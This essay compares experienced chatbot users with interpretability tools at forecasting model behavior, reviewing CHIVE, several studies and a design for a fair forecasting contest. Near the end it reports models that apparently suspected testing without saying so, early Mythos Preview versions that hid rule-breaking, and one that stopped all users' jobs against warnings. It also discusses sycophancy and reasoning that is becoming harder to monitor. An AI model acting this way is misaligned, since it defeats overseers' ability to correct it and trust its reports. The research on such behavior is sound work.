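In the other case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel named "xqc", though the user had not mentioned any channel. The name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when an edit replaced it with a made-up name, Gemma stopped looking up xqc. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were full of famous streamers. Opus concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that the default didn't matter, so its estimate moved in the wrong direction, from 56% to 32%.

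This may be why the same kinds of tools did better in audits of fine-tuned models. A secret that researchers trained into a model can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to flag. When Gemma misreads a function, the cause is in the prompt, among hundreds of other words that might have caused the error.

### What CHIVE can't test

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out interventions because editing the prompt would be the same as running the experiment, and editing the activations would come close to it. This rule makes sense for a prediction test, but it excludes the kind of evidence that mechanistic explanations mostly rely on. All three tools also read activations. CHIVE did not include circuit tracing or relevance patching, which might have supplied the missing causal evidence.

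Nobody knows how high a score is possible. Some results may be unpredictable for anyone who hasn't run the experiment, so an AUROC of 0.81 could be close to the limit. The claims also come from behavior that surprised Opus, so scores on them are weak evidence of how well anyone would predict a model's routine replies.

The test's most important limitation is that rerunning Gemma would answer every question in it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is nearly unavoidable. People most need interpretability tools when they have no other way to check the answer. In the reports it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic used such tools to look for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so, and mostly hedged about how far to trust them. A test needs known answers, so it has to use a substitute task with questions of the same form. A tool's performance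 on the substitute is some evidence of how far to trust it in cases that nobody can check.

The tools' output usually mentioned the relevant concepts but left out how they were connected. That is a strong reason not to rely on such a tool to decide whether a suspicion of being tested *caused* a chatbot to stay with Canberra. The omission matters less if the tool is only used to find out whether the suspicion was there at all, a use CHIVE didn't test.

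### Guessing the cause without a tool

Even an unreliable tool may be worth having for the hypotheses it suggests, provided that people would not have guessed them anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA in this way, and their paper has four cases in which it pointed to the cause of a strange behavior:

- A model answered an English prompt in Russian. Its training data included prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language.
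- A model ignored a wrong result from a calculator and reported the right answer without comment. It had already worked out the answer itself.
- A model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. It had chosen the rhyming word before starting the line.
- A model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning reached the right one. It had memorized the problem with a wrong answer during training.

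Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tool was needed to find these causes. They described each behavior without its cause and asked two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best guesses at the cause. Each model tried each case ten times, and Opus 4.8 judged whether any guess matched the cause the tool had found. A matching guess was among the first three in 74 of the 80 attempts and came first in 57. For each model on each case, at least 60% of attempts had a match in the first three guesses.

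There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced their wording. One case may also have been too easy, because Anthropic published evidence in March 2025 that its models plan rhymes ahead, and Opus 4.5 could have learned about it in training. Opus 4.5 guessed that cause first in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Opus 4.1.

Even so, the result weakens the case for using tools to generate hypotheses about a behavior that somebody has already noticed. The tools also didn't help on CHIVE, which measures the ability to choose between plausible causes. This counts against the defense that the tool picked out the right cause from several plausible ones.

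The result doesn't affect other kinds of search. Someone scanning a hundred thousand transcripts for anything odd, or auditing a model for a hidden habit, has no behavior to describe yet. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be valuable for both tasks, but they expect that a leading model can nearly always guess the approximate cause of a known behavior within 10 to 100 tries. Nobody has tried the same test on people who use these models every day.

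### Practice at predicting one model

CHIVE's experiments can also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each example contained one of the model's own conversations followed by a claim, and the model learned to answer yes or no.

Both models improved a great deal. On new claims, including some from a different source of conversations, their AUROCs came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's. They also improved on questions about a form of sycophancy that the training had not targeted. The models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the user added an opinion to each, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole." The question was whether the model's verdict would change without that opinion.

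Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that the opinion had changed its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 9% of those where it hadn't. Opus's rates on the same cases were 67% and 12%. Qwen3.5-397B still gave that answer in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, up from none.

A model might do well at this because it has privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outsider lacks. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained fresh copies of both on claims about Llama. In each case the outsider predicted the target model as well as the target predicted itself, so they found no sign of privileged access. Other researchers found some signs of it in the same two models, using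 a narrower test with planted hints. Mayne and colleagues' results also pointed to a small advantage for a model's own explanations. Privileged access, if it exists, seems weak or limited to some tasks.

The trained outsider is the closest equivalent to an experienced user in these experiments. It learned about the other model only from records of that model's behavior, without access to its internals. After this training, a model with 8 billion parameters approached or matched the much more capable Opus, which had only the transcript.

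On the unfiltered claims, the two models trained on their own behavior did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 and 0.033. Most of the advantage came from claims whose cause was hard to state clearly, which is where one would expect tacit knowledge to matter. On the filtered claims, though, the trained models only matched Opus, even though they had seen tens of thousands of controlled experiments with the results attached. No user has that kind of practice. Someone who chats with Qwen every day rarely sees ten replies to the same prompt, let alone ten more to an edited one.

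Training the models to explain their behavior in words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the outcome of an edit but made stronger models' predictions worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Brackets in an unfamiliar order

Experience should help users least on inputs unlike any they have seen, where even a large record of past behavior may fit several incompatible predictions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a simple version of this problem and tried to solve it by looking inside the models.

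Researchers trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "()))". The counting rule accepts "())(", but the nesting rule rejects it because the second closing bracket comes before the second opening one. The training data contained no strings on which the two rules disagree.

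All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so watching them there would reveal almost nothing about which rule they had learned. Their behavior varied widely on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them, in line with the nesting rule. Another 18 followed neither rule and based their answers on the first bracket alone, a shortcut that would have failed on the training data.

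Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the models' attention heads, the Transformer components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. At the end of a string, where the model gives its verdict, some heads treated the positions that break the nesting rule differently from the rest. In "()))" these are the third and fourth brackets, because by then the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. The researchers counted a head as doing this if it gave all such positions more attention than the others, or all of them less, in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

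The forecast was that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head, so the method missed the rest.

Li and colleagues also compared this forecast with one based only on each model's training setup, not its internals. The setup consisted of the number of layers, the number of heads, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows AUROCs for models that the forecasters had not seen.

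| Basis of the forecast | Other models with the same setup were available | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training setup only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Past experience with similar models gave the best forecasts when such models were available. For a new setup, it was barely better than guessing, while the attention patterns kept much of their predictive value. An experienced user might have the same trouble with a new kind of model. But the evidence comes from only six setups, and an AUROC of 0.73 still leaves many mistakes.

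The obvious explanation, that these heads find the misplaced brackets and the model uses what they find, did not hold for all of them. Li and colleagues tested it by ablation, which here meant forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with heads that picked out the misplaced brackets in the new strings then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. But models with another type of qualifying head, which attended to the correctly placed brackets, followed the rule more. This second type was a good sign that a model had learned the rule, even though it interfered with following it.

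A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model must move "does" to the front and leave "doesn't" where it is. The training sentences didn't show whether to move the first such verb or the main one. Heads that attended to the main verb predicted which models would get the new sentences right (AUROC 0.76), but ablating them changed almost nothing.

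Li and colleagues are content with this because they take an instrumentalist view and want forecasts, whether or not the head is part of the mechanism. For anyone who wants to know the mechanism, the ablations show that an explanation can predict accurately and still be wrong about the cause, since the obvious explanation would have passed a test of prediction alone.

The forecasts also depended on Li and colleagues knowing both candidate rules in advance, and they designed their search around one of them. They could confirm the pattern only because they had already measured many models' behavior on the new strings. Nobody has a list of the rules that a commercial chatbot might have learned, or hundreds of versions of it to compare. Anyone who thought of trying "())(" could settle the question for a particular model within seconds, so the method is useful only for inputs that nobody has thought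 of.

### Telling when an answer is wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result in favor of looking inside a full-sized language model. The team predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after small changes to the questions. One task asks whether an item's price falls between two others. Llama was right 96% of the time when prices were in dollars, 91% when they were in lira, and 80% when the question contained typing errors.

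Their best method relies on knowing how Llama normally solves the task. For the price question, earlier research found that Llama compares the item's price with each limit, and located where it stores the results. The method takes the stored result from the new question and inserts it into Llama's processing of older questions it answered correctly. If Llama's answers to those questions then change as the normal procedure implies, it probably used that procedure on the new question too, and its answer there is likely to be right.

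This method did best on eight of the ten kinds of change. On average, it improved AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used either Llama's confidence in its answer or a probe that did not account for how the model solves the task. With prices in lira, confidence and the standard probe both scored 0.63, and the new method scored 0.86. When the names in another task came from a different language, confidence scored 0.77 and the new method scored 0.997.

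The new method's advantage depended on the questions being unfamiliar. On ordinary price questions, a standard probe scored 0.96 and the new method 0.91. Confidence also scored higher than the new method, 0.93 to 0.86, on an instruction-following task with longer prompts. The new method's advantage was smaller on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, where researchers know little about the procedure Llama uses.

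Huang and colleagues also found that some of the values Llama stores in its early layers strongly affect its answers but barely predict its errors. Llama probably computes these values correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

These results don't conflict with CHIVE's. Huang and colleagues intervened on the activations, which CHIVE doesn't allow, and they chose tasks that researchers had already studied in detail. They also predicted whether Llama's answer could be trusted, not what it would be. Their method can't predict the answer in advance because Llama has to process the new question first. The method isn't useful to a person on the price task, because anyone can compare two prices. It would be useful when the user can't check the answer, but researchers often haven't worked out the mechanism for those tasks.

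### A competition on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that applies the same idea to much stronger models. The competition builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems solve very hard mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that has solved it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new names, typing errors or irrelevant extra information. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The Fields Model Initiative, which runs the contest, presents it as a way to tell which AI "truly understands the problem".

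Mathematicians wrote a short program for each problem that computes the correct answer from the problem's numbers, so the organizers can generate as many variants as they like. In trials, rephrasing one problem cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%. Qwen3-8B's success rate on another problem fell from 100% to 10% when the organizers made the problem unsolvable and the model had to notice this. The organizers planned to use 180 problems and at least eight models, which would give about 1,200 cases for training and 240 for the final test.

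Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities or other black-box statistics, so the contest directly compares interpretability tools with methods that don't use a model's internals. The organizers expect that a model's visible behavior on the original problem usually won't be enough, but say contrary evidence would also be valuable. In a pilot with one small model, a probe on its activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the probe may be no better than guessing, and the classifier may be no better than the probe. Štefánik and colleagues planned to publish the final ranking on December 1, 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

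People can't compete as forecasters in this contest, because every entry must be a program that runs offline on secret problems. The other three projects had no human baseline either. Karvonen and colleagues compared tools with language models, Li and colleagues compared attention patterns with training setups, and Huang and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores and probes. Of the four, CHIVE would be the easiest to try on experienced users. Each question has a conversation of at most 8,000 characters and a claim to accept or reject, and Karvonen and colleagues have released the whole set.

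## How to run a fair comparison

Most of the methods needed to test experienced users and interpretability tools in the same way already exist. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes contests in which individuals, teams and algorithms compete on equal terms to see which give the most accurate probabilities. Researchers in expert elicitation, the practice of collecting numerical judgments from specialists, have also studied how to choose forecasters and check their answers.

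The closest precedent is a very small study described in *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026). Four novices and four experts each answered ten questions about how well language models would write code. They used ordinary chatbots for five questions and a specialized prediction tool that didn't look inside the models for the other five. The study mainly collected participants' ratings of the predictions, and five of seven participants thought the tool had made them more accurate.

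### Six groups of forecasters

A full experiment would have six groups forecast the same questions about one chatbot:

1. the base rate;
2. a language model that reads the transcript;
3. newcomers to the chatbot;
4. newcomers with an interpretability tool;
5. experienced users;
6. experienced users with the tool.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Language model and base rate | How much a reader can learn from the text alone |
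| Experienced users and newcomers | What experience with this chatbot is worth |
| Experienced users and language model | Whether people know something that a cheap automated predictor misses |
| Newcomers with and without the tool | How much the tool helps people who lack experience |
| Newcomers with the tool and experienced users | Whether the tool can replace experience |
| Experienced users with and without the tool | Whether the tool adds anything to experience |

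The last comparison matters most. The case for testing tools against experienced users requires only that a tool improve those users' forecasts, since a company with in-house testers can use both the testers and the tool. If the tool helps newcomers but not experienced users, it probably gives newcomers what they would have learned through practice, which could still be useful when a model is new.

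Researchers should randomly assign who gets the tool within each human group. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used random assignment to test whether training and teamwork improve forecasts.

Experience is harder to assign, and people who choose to spend a year with a chatbot may differ from other people in many ways. The newcomers should therefore be long-time users of a rival chatbot. Both groups could then predict the behavior of both chatbots, and each group would be the newcomers to the other group's chatbot. A more expensive option is to pay a random half of the newcomers to practice for three months.

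The tool needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial chatbots unless the company runs the study itself. Outside researchers would have to use a model with downloadable weights, and might struggle to find people who have used it every day.

### Who counts as experienced

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical trials, advises researchers to define who counts as an expert before recruiting any. For a chatbot, an expert might be someone whose account records show 200 hours with the current version in the past six months.

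Hours of use alone would be a weak guide to how well someone predicts a model's behavior. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 people predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not the ones their colleagues had recommended.

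Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies in which established specialists gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. On ten questions, a well-calibrated specialist should miss about once. Three or more misses could still be bad luck, since the chance of that is 7%, but the chance of five or more is only 0.2%. By a test of this kind, only 87 of 320 specialists gave ranges that fitted the facts reasonably well.

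Colson and Cooke address this by scoring specialists on seed questions, whose answers the organizers already know or soon will. These questions have to come from the specialists' own field, because scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict performance in that field. For chatbot users, the organizers could use 50 past conversations with the same chatbot, each cut off just before the reply that users have to predict. They could then report one result for everyone with enough hours of use and another for the quarter of that group with the best seed scores.

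Past scores seem to identify good forecasters. Mellers and colleagues picked the top 2% from the first year of a tournament on world politics, and these people beat every other group on new questions in the second year. But they worked together in elite teams that year, so teamwork probably explains some of their success.

Volunteers may also be unrepresentative of users in general. People who enjoy long, exploratory conversations with a chatbot may be keener to take part than people who use it to fix spreadsheets, and the two groups probably know different things about it. Jiang and colleagues suggest recording why people decline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires reports with a human baseline to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how researchers recruited them.

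### Four kinds of question

Experienced users should do best in situations they meet every day, while tools may have an advantage when a behavior is hidden. The test should therefore contain equal numbers of four kinds of question:

- **Familiar behavior.** Will the chatbot back down over Canberra when the user objects without giving a reason? The organizers would draw these cases at random from real conversations.
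- **Edited prompts.** If the objection is only "Are you sure?", will the chatbot back down much less often? The questions that Karvonen and colleagues released have this form.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** Will the chatbot back down if the objection appears as a comment in an uploaded spreadsheet? Account records can show whether any of the participants has tried something similar.
- **Planted hidden behavior.** Researchers secretly train a copy of the chatbot to give in to anyone who claims to be a teacher. Forecasters see ten conversations with the copy and predict its replies in others. Since tools' success depends on how researchers plant a behavior, they should plant each one in several ways.

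The organizers should report results for each kind of behavior separately, because the mix of questions can determine which group wins. Suppose experienced users beat newcomers who have the tool by 6 percentage points on familiar behavior and lose by 6 on planted behavior. The experienced users would win by 3 points overall if three-quarters of the questions concerned familiar behavior and the rest planted behavior, and lose by 3 if the proportions were reversed.

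Each question also needs an exact rule for what counts as a yes. A chatbot might reply, "You may be right, but most sources say Canberra," and forecasters could disagree about whether it has backed down. The agencies that collected the reef data checked Hemming and colleagues' 14 questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues recommend a practice question and a review by two independent specialists. They also recommend publishing the whole plan before the first session, which would prevent the organizers from dropping awkward questions later.

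### The Brier score

For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a user predicts a 70% chance that the chatbot will back down and it does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the chatbot holds firm, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0.25. Mellers and colleagues used an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice as large.

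Forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by giving their real opinion. A user who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same user exaggerates to 90%, the expected average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for someone who always gives 50%.

Since the chatbot's replies vary, the organizers should score each forecast against many replies to the same prompt. If the chatbot backs down in 24 of 30 replies, a 70% forecast scores 0.17 on average, while a perfect forecast of 80% scores 0.16. The experiment must be able to detect differences as small as 0.01, since they can represent an error of ten percentage points.

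Users can also be paid according to their scores. If each question pays $1 minus the Brier score in dollars, a user who believes an outcome has a 70% chance will earn 79 cents on average by reporting 70% and 75 cents by reporting 90%. A single prize for the best forecaster would undermine this incentive to be honest, because someone competing against dozens of others may have a better chance of winning with extreme forecasts. Mellers and colleagues paid participants a fixed amount regardless of accuracy and published the scores of the top 10% in each group.

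### Equal conditions

All forecasters should have the same time for each question. In the *Litmus (Re)Agent* study, novices spent 13.7 minutes per question with the tool and 5.9 without it, so any improvement might have come from thinking for longer. Forecasters should also see the same transcript and the same past conversations, as in the tests by Zhong and colleagues. Those with the tool might get five queries per question, to use within the same time limit.

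Nobody may run the chatbot during the test. Participants should also not consult other language models, or the experienced users' forecasts may come from a language model. Supervised sessions would be the safest way to enforce both rules. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes an online study that relied partly on participants' honesty. The study excluded 31 of 202 participants for failing attention checks, leaving out required ratings or admitting that they had cheated.

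People who know the chatbot well may be bad at expressing what they know as probabilities. Mellers and colleagues found that about 45 minutes of training in probability improved forecasts for the rest of the year. Every human forecaster should get this training, so that experienced users don't lose just because they say 99% when they mean "probably".

### How many questions

Suppose the experienced users forecast 200 questions, with an average score of 0.18 without the tool and 0.17 with it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference on each question before averaging. A question that is hard for one group is usually hard for the other, so subtracting the scores removes much of this shared variation.

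If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their average is 0.15/√200, or about 0.0106. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.01, from about −0.011 to +0.031. The result is inconclusive because the tool may have improved the forecasts a good deal or made them slightly worse.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 requires (2.8 × 0.15/0.01)² = 42², or about 1,760 questions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With about 440 questions of each kind, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.02 or more within any one kind.

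These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. Four questions about edits to the same Canberra conversation provide less information than four questions about different conversations. When Miller allowed for related questions in a reading test, the standard error tripled. Even if the standard error only doubled, the experiment would need four times as many questions, so it is better to ask only one question about each conversation.

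One person can't carefully forecast all 1,760 conversations, which would take 88 hours at three minutes each. If each person forecasts 84, which takes about four hours, 21 people can cover every conversation once. Getting three forecasts per conversation would require 63 people in each of the four human groups, or about 250 in total. About a quarter of the participants in Hemming and colleagues' study withdrew before the final round, so the organizers should recruit more people than they need.

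The margin of error also has to reflect differences between people, because a different group of 63 users might do better or worse. To account for this, Hase and Bansal repeatedly resampled both participants and questions at random and recalculated the result.

Six groups make 15 pairs, and with four kinds of question there are 60 comparisons. Even if no group were better than any other, about three would pass the 5% threshold by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes software that corrects for this with Holm's procedure. The smallest of the 60 p-values has to be below 0.05/60, the next below 0.05/59, and so on until one fails. The organizers should also name one main comparison in advance. The obvious choice is between experienced users who have the tool and experienced users who don't.

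### When a losing tool is worth having

A tool can do worse than experienced users and still be useful to them. Suppose an experienced user alone gets 70 out of 100 yes/no questions right, a newcomer relying entirely on the tool gets 65, and an experienced user with the tool gets 78. The tool alone does 5 points worse than the experienced user, but it improves the experienced user's score by 8.

A user with the tool can score higher than either would alone because the user and the tool make different mistakes. Out of 100 questions, they might both be right on 45 and both wrong on 10. On the other 45 they disagree, and the user is right on 25 and the tool on 20. A user who ignores the tool gets 45 + 25 = 70. To reach 78, the user has to choose the right answer in 33 of the 45 disagreements, which requires some sense of when the tool is reliable. A user who picks sides at random would average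 67.5, which is worse than ignoring the tool.

A second opinion from a colleague might help as much as the tool. In the final round of Hemming and colleagues' study, most groups of five to nine people had average forecasts that were more accurate than those of three-quarters of the individuals. Averaging the forecasts of all 58 remaining participants was no more accurate than averaging those of a typical small group. With three forecasts per question, the organizers could check whether averaging experienced users' forecasts also gets 78 right. If it does, a company could ask a few more testers instead of buying the tool.

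### What could go wrong

Whoever chooses the questions can favor one side without meaning to. A tool's developers will tend to think of cases where it works, and enthusiastic users will remember the chatbot's famous oddities. Each side could propose the same number of questions, and the organizers could draw the final set at random from both lists. Forecasters should also have to answer every question they receive. Mellers and colleagues let people choose which questions to answer, and then had to adjust the scores for difficulty.

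The questions from Karvonen and colleagues are public, so a user may have read about Gemma's mistake with random numbers, and a language model may have learned about it in training. Using new conversations would avoid this problem. Forecasters can legitimately draw on their experience that the chatbot often gives in about capital cities, but not on their memory of the result of the exact test prompt, so they should report any prompt they recognize.

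The chatbot may also change during the study. Similarly, Hemming and colleagues had to drop a question about stranded turtles because the method of counting them unexpectedly changed before the answer was known. If the model's weights are downloadable, researchers can keep using the same copy. Otherwise they need to check for changes, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method. The method compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance, and sets in advance the largest difference that can be ignored. The organizers could do this before the study and then repeat the same prompts every week.

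A tool can look worthless if the people testing it don't know how to use it. *CafGa* (2025) reports that experts gave an explanation tool an average of 5.0 for ease of use, while non-experts gave it 3.0 and struggled with its basic concepts. Hase and Bansal required their participants to pass a test on the explanations before they could continue, and two failed. Even that may not be enough preparation, because it would be unfair to compare a year's experience with the chatbot to an afternoon's training on the tool. Some participants should have several weeks to practice with the tool.

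Finally, the organizers must not pick the best human forecaster after seeing the results. If 50 people answer 100 yes/no questions by flipping coins, the luckiest will probably get about 61 right. Picking the best answer to each question afterward inflates the human score even more. If two users are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will be right on 91% of the questions, but nobody can tell in advance which one to believe when they disagree.

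*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at research. At least two experts try each task, with the same time and computing budgets, and the best human attempt becomes the expert baseline. This baseline is a reasonable measure of what skilled people can achieve, but it would greatly exaggerate how well a typical experienced user can forecast.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, measured a milder form of the problem. In 33 studies, they compared a plain average of specialists' judgments with one that gave more weight to those who had scored well. The weighted average did better in 32 studies when they tested it on the same questions used to set the weights, but in only 26 on other questions. Past performance is worth using, as long as the organizers choose the best users by their scores on the seed questions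 and test them on new ones.

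## What a win for tacit knowledge would mean

Suppose a company runs this experiment and its experienced users predict the model's behavior better than the interpretability tool does. The company's next step should depend on which questions the users did better on and whether the tool improved their forecasts.

### Experienced users win everywhere

In the most one-sided result, experienced users would forecast better than both the language model and the newcomers with the tool on all four kinds of question, and having the tool would not improve their forecasts. The company would have good reason to consult these users before each release and to stop using the tool for forecasting. Anyone who still vouched for the tool's explanations would have to cite another test that the explanations pass.

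Even if tacit knowledge won, the model's internals would in one sense still hold useful information, because the weights and the prompt together fix the probability of every possible reply. The tool may have failed to extract the relevant information, or the people reading its output may not have known how to use it. In Pando, sparse autoencoders added nothing, while relevance patching raised accuracy by almost five points on the same models. A researcher who had tried only sparse autoencoders might have wrongly concluded that the internals held no useful information.

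The organizers could test this by adding a group of experienced users who are told the true cause of each planted behavior (for example, that the chatbot gives in to anyone who claims to be a teacher) instead of seeing the tool's output. If this group forecasts much better than experienced users with the tool, the problem is the tool or its presentation. If knowing the cause doesn't help either, the experienced users had probably worked it out already, and no tool could have added much.

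There is also some direct evidence that a model's internals can reveal things that a transcript doesn't. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural-language autoencoder to find cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they corroborated the findings with other methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes rare episodes in which early versions of that model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, even where the model's text left its awareness ambiguous. Although this evidence is weaker than a successful forecast would be, because nobody can check what the model really knew, a tool would get no credit for such findings in a contest over visible replies.

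### Experienced users win on familiar behavior only

A narrower win seems more likely, since intuition works best where feedback is quick and clear. If experienced users beat the tools only on everyday conversations, a company could give their judgment a lot of weight on matters such as tone and flattery, but it would have no reason to rely on their assurance that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations.

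Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview illustrates the danger. In February 2026, a small group had 24 hours to test an early version before staff could use it in tools that act on the company's own systems. They ran about a dozen kinds of check, including attacks by security specialists and a replay of a week of real coding requests. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

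The most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored everyday use. For example, when a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic says earlier testing missed this behavior because its automated auditor has trouble faking very long sessions, the worst behaviors are rare, a small group can't produce the variety of situations that a whole company does, and the deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

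Interpretability researchers were also on the testing team, so this case doesn't show that tools beat testers. If anything, it favors long use over short tests, because the problems showed up in ordinary work, although noticing a problem after it happens is different from predicting it.

### Experienced users do better still with the tool

The tool might predict less accurately than experienced users but still improve their forecasts, as in the example where a user went from 70 correct answers to 78. It would then pass, because the argument for comparing tools with experienced users calls for testing whether a tool improves their forecasts. The company should give the tool to its testers rather than replace them with it.

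That still wouldn't prove that the tool's explanations are correct. The company would first have to check that a false explanation or a colleague's opinion wouldn't help just as much. A misleading account of the mechanism can still produce a real improvement, as with some of the attention heads Li and colleagues studied.

Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability, proposes a similar combination of people and tools in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. If livelihood and reputation depended on judging a particular model's risk, Potts would form large, diverse teams of people and AI systems to look for the model's weaknesses, and would rely on them for the core risk assessments in the near term. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, using analyses of activations to support the testing and to prepare for when behavioral tests begin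 to fail, which Potts considers inevitable as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

The reason to rely on testing now is its record. Potts writes that in the GPT-4o case, as far as the public knows, no mechanistic analysis gave a warning or contributed to the solution. But the teams Potts proposes would search for failures, not forecast replies. A company could sensibly adopt the plan even if its testers had lost the forecasting contest, because a good searcher only needs to succeed occasionally.

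### Nobody beats the language model

Perhaps neither experienced users nor people using the tool will predict better than a language model that reads the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues found this for three tools. In that case, the company could leave routine forecasts to the language model, which is much cheaper, and would need another reason to pay for months of practice or for the tool.

A tie could mean that the users and the tool both predicted the chatbot's behavior as well as possible on these questions. To check, the organizers could add a forecaster trained on thousands of past experiments with the same chatbot. If it did better than both, the users and the tool had missed something that could be learned.

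A tie wouldn't make testers unnecessary, because a transcript reader answers only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. If OpenAI had asked a transcript reader only how well the GPT-4o update would write code, even a perfect forecast would not have revealed the update's sycophancy.

The tie might not last either. A transcript reader depends on what the model writes, and often on its written reasoning. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as the technology develops. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gives two signs of this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.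 If the trend continues, transcripts will contain less of what leads to a reply. This would also hurt experienced users, who read the same text. A result from one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to the next, and somebody would have to rerun the contest.

### The limits of tacit knowledge

Even when testers have a good forecasting record, basing a safety decision on their judgment has problems, including that outsiders can't inspect it. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to decide whether a model could dramatically speed up AI research, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. Its automated tests were no longer informative because recent models did too well on them. The company decided that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, mainly because staff had used it extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to replacing them. Anthropic calls this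 a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, says its basis is "inherently difficult" to make legible, and holds the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Not all the staff agreed. Of the 18 surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic didn't talk with them to clarify their answers, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model.

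To convey the intuition, Anthropic published some of the model's failures. In one, a user asked whether the interface that programs use to access Claude accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes and then no, with a confident explanation each time, and settled the question only when the user told it to try. A good engineer would have tried it sooner, but readers can't tell whether such failures are typical, or weigh them against the successes that staff saw in the same weeks. The officer may well be right, but a regulator who disagrees has no calculation to check.

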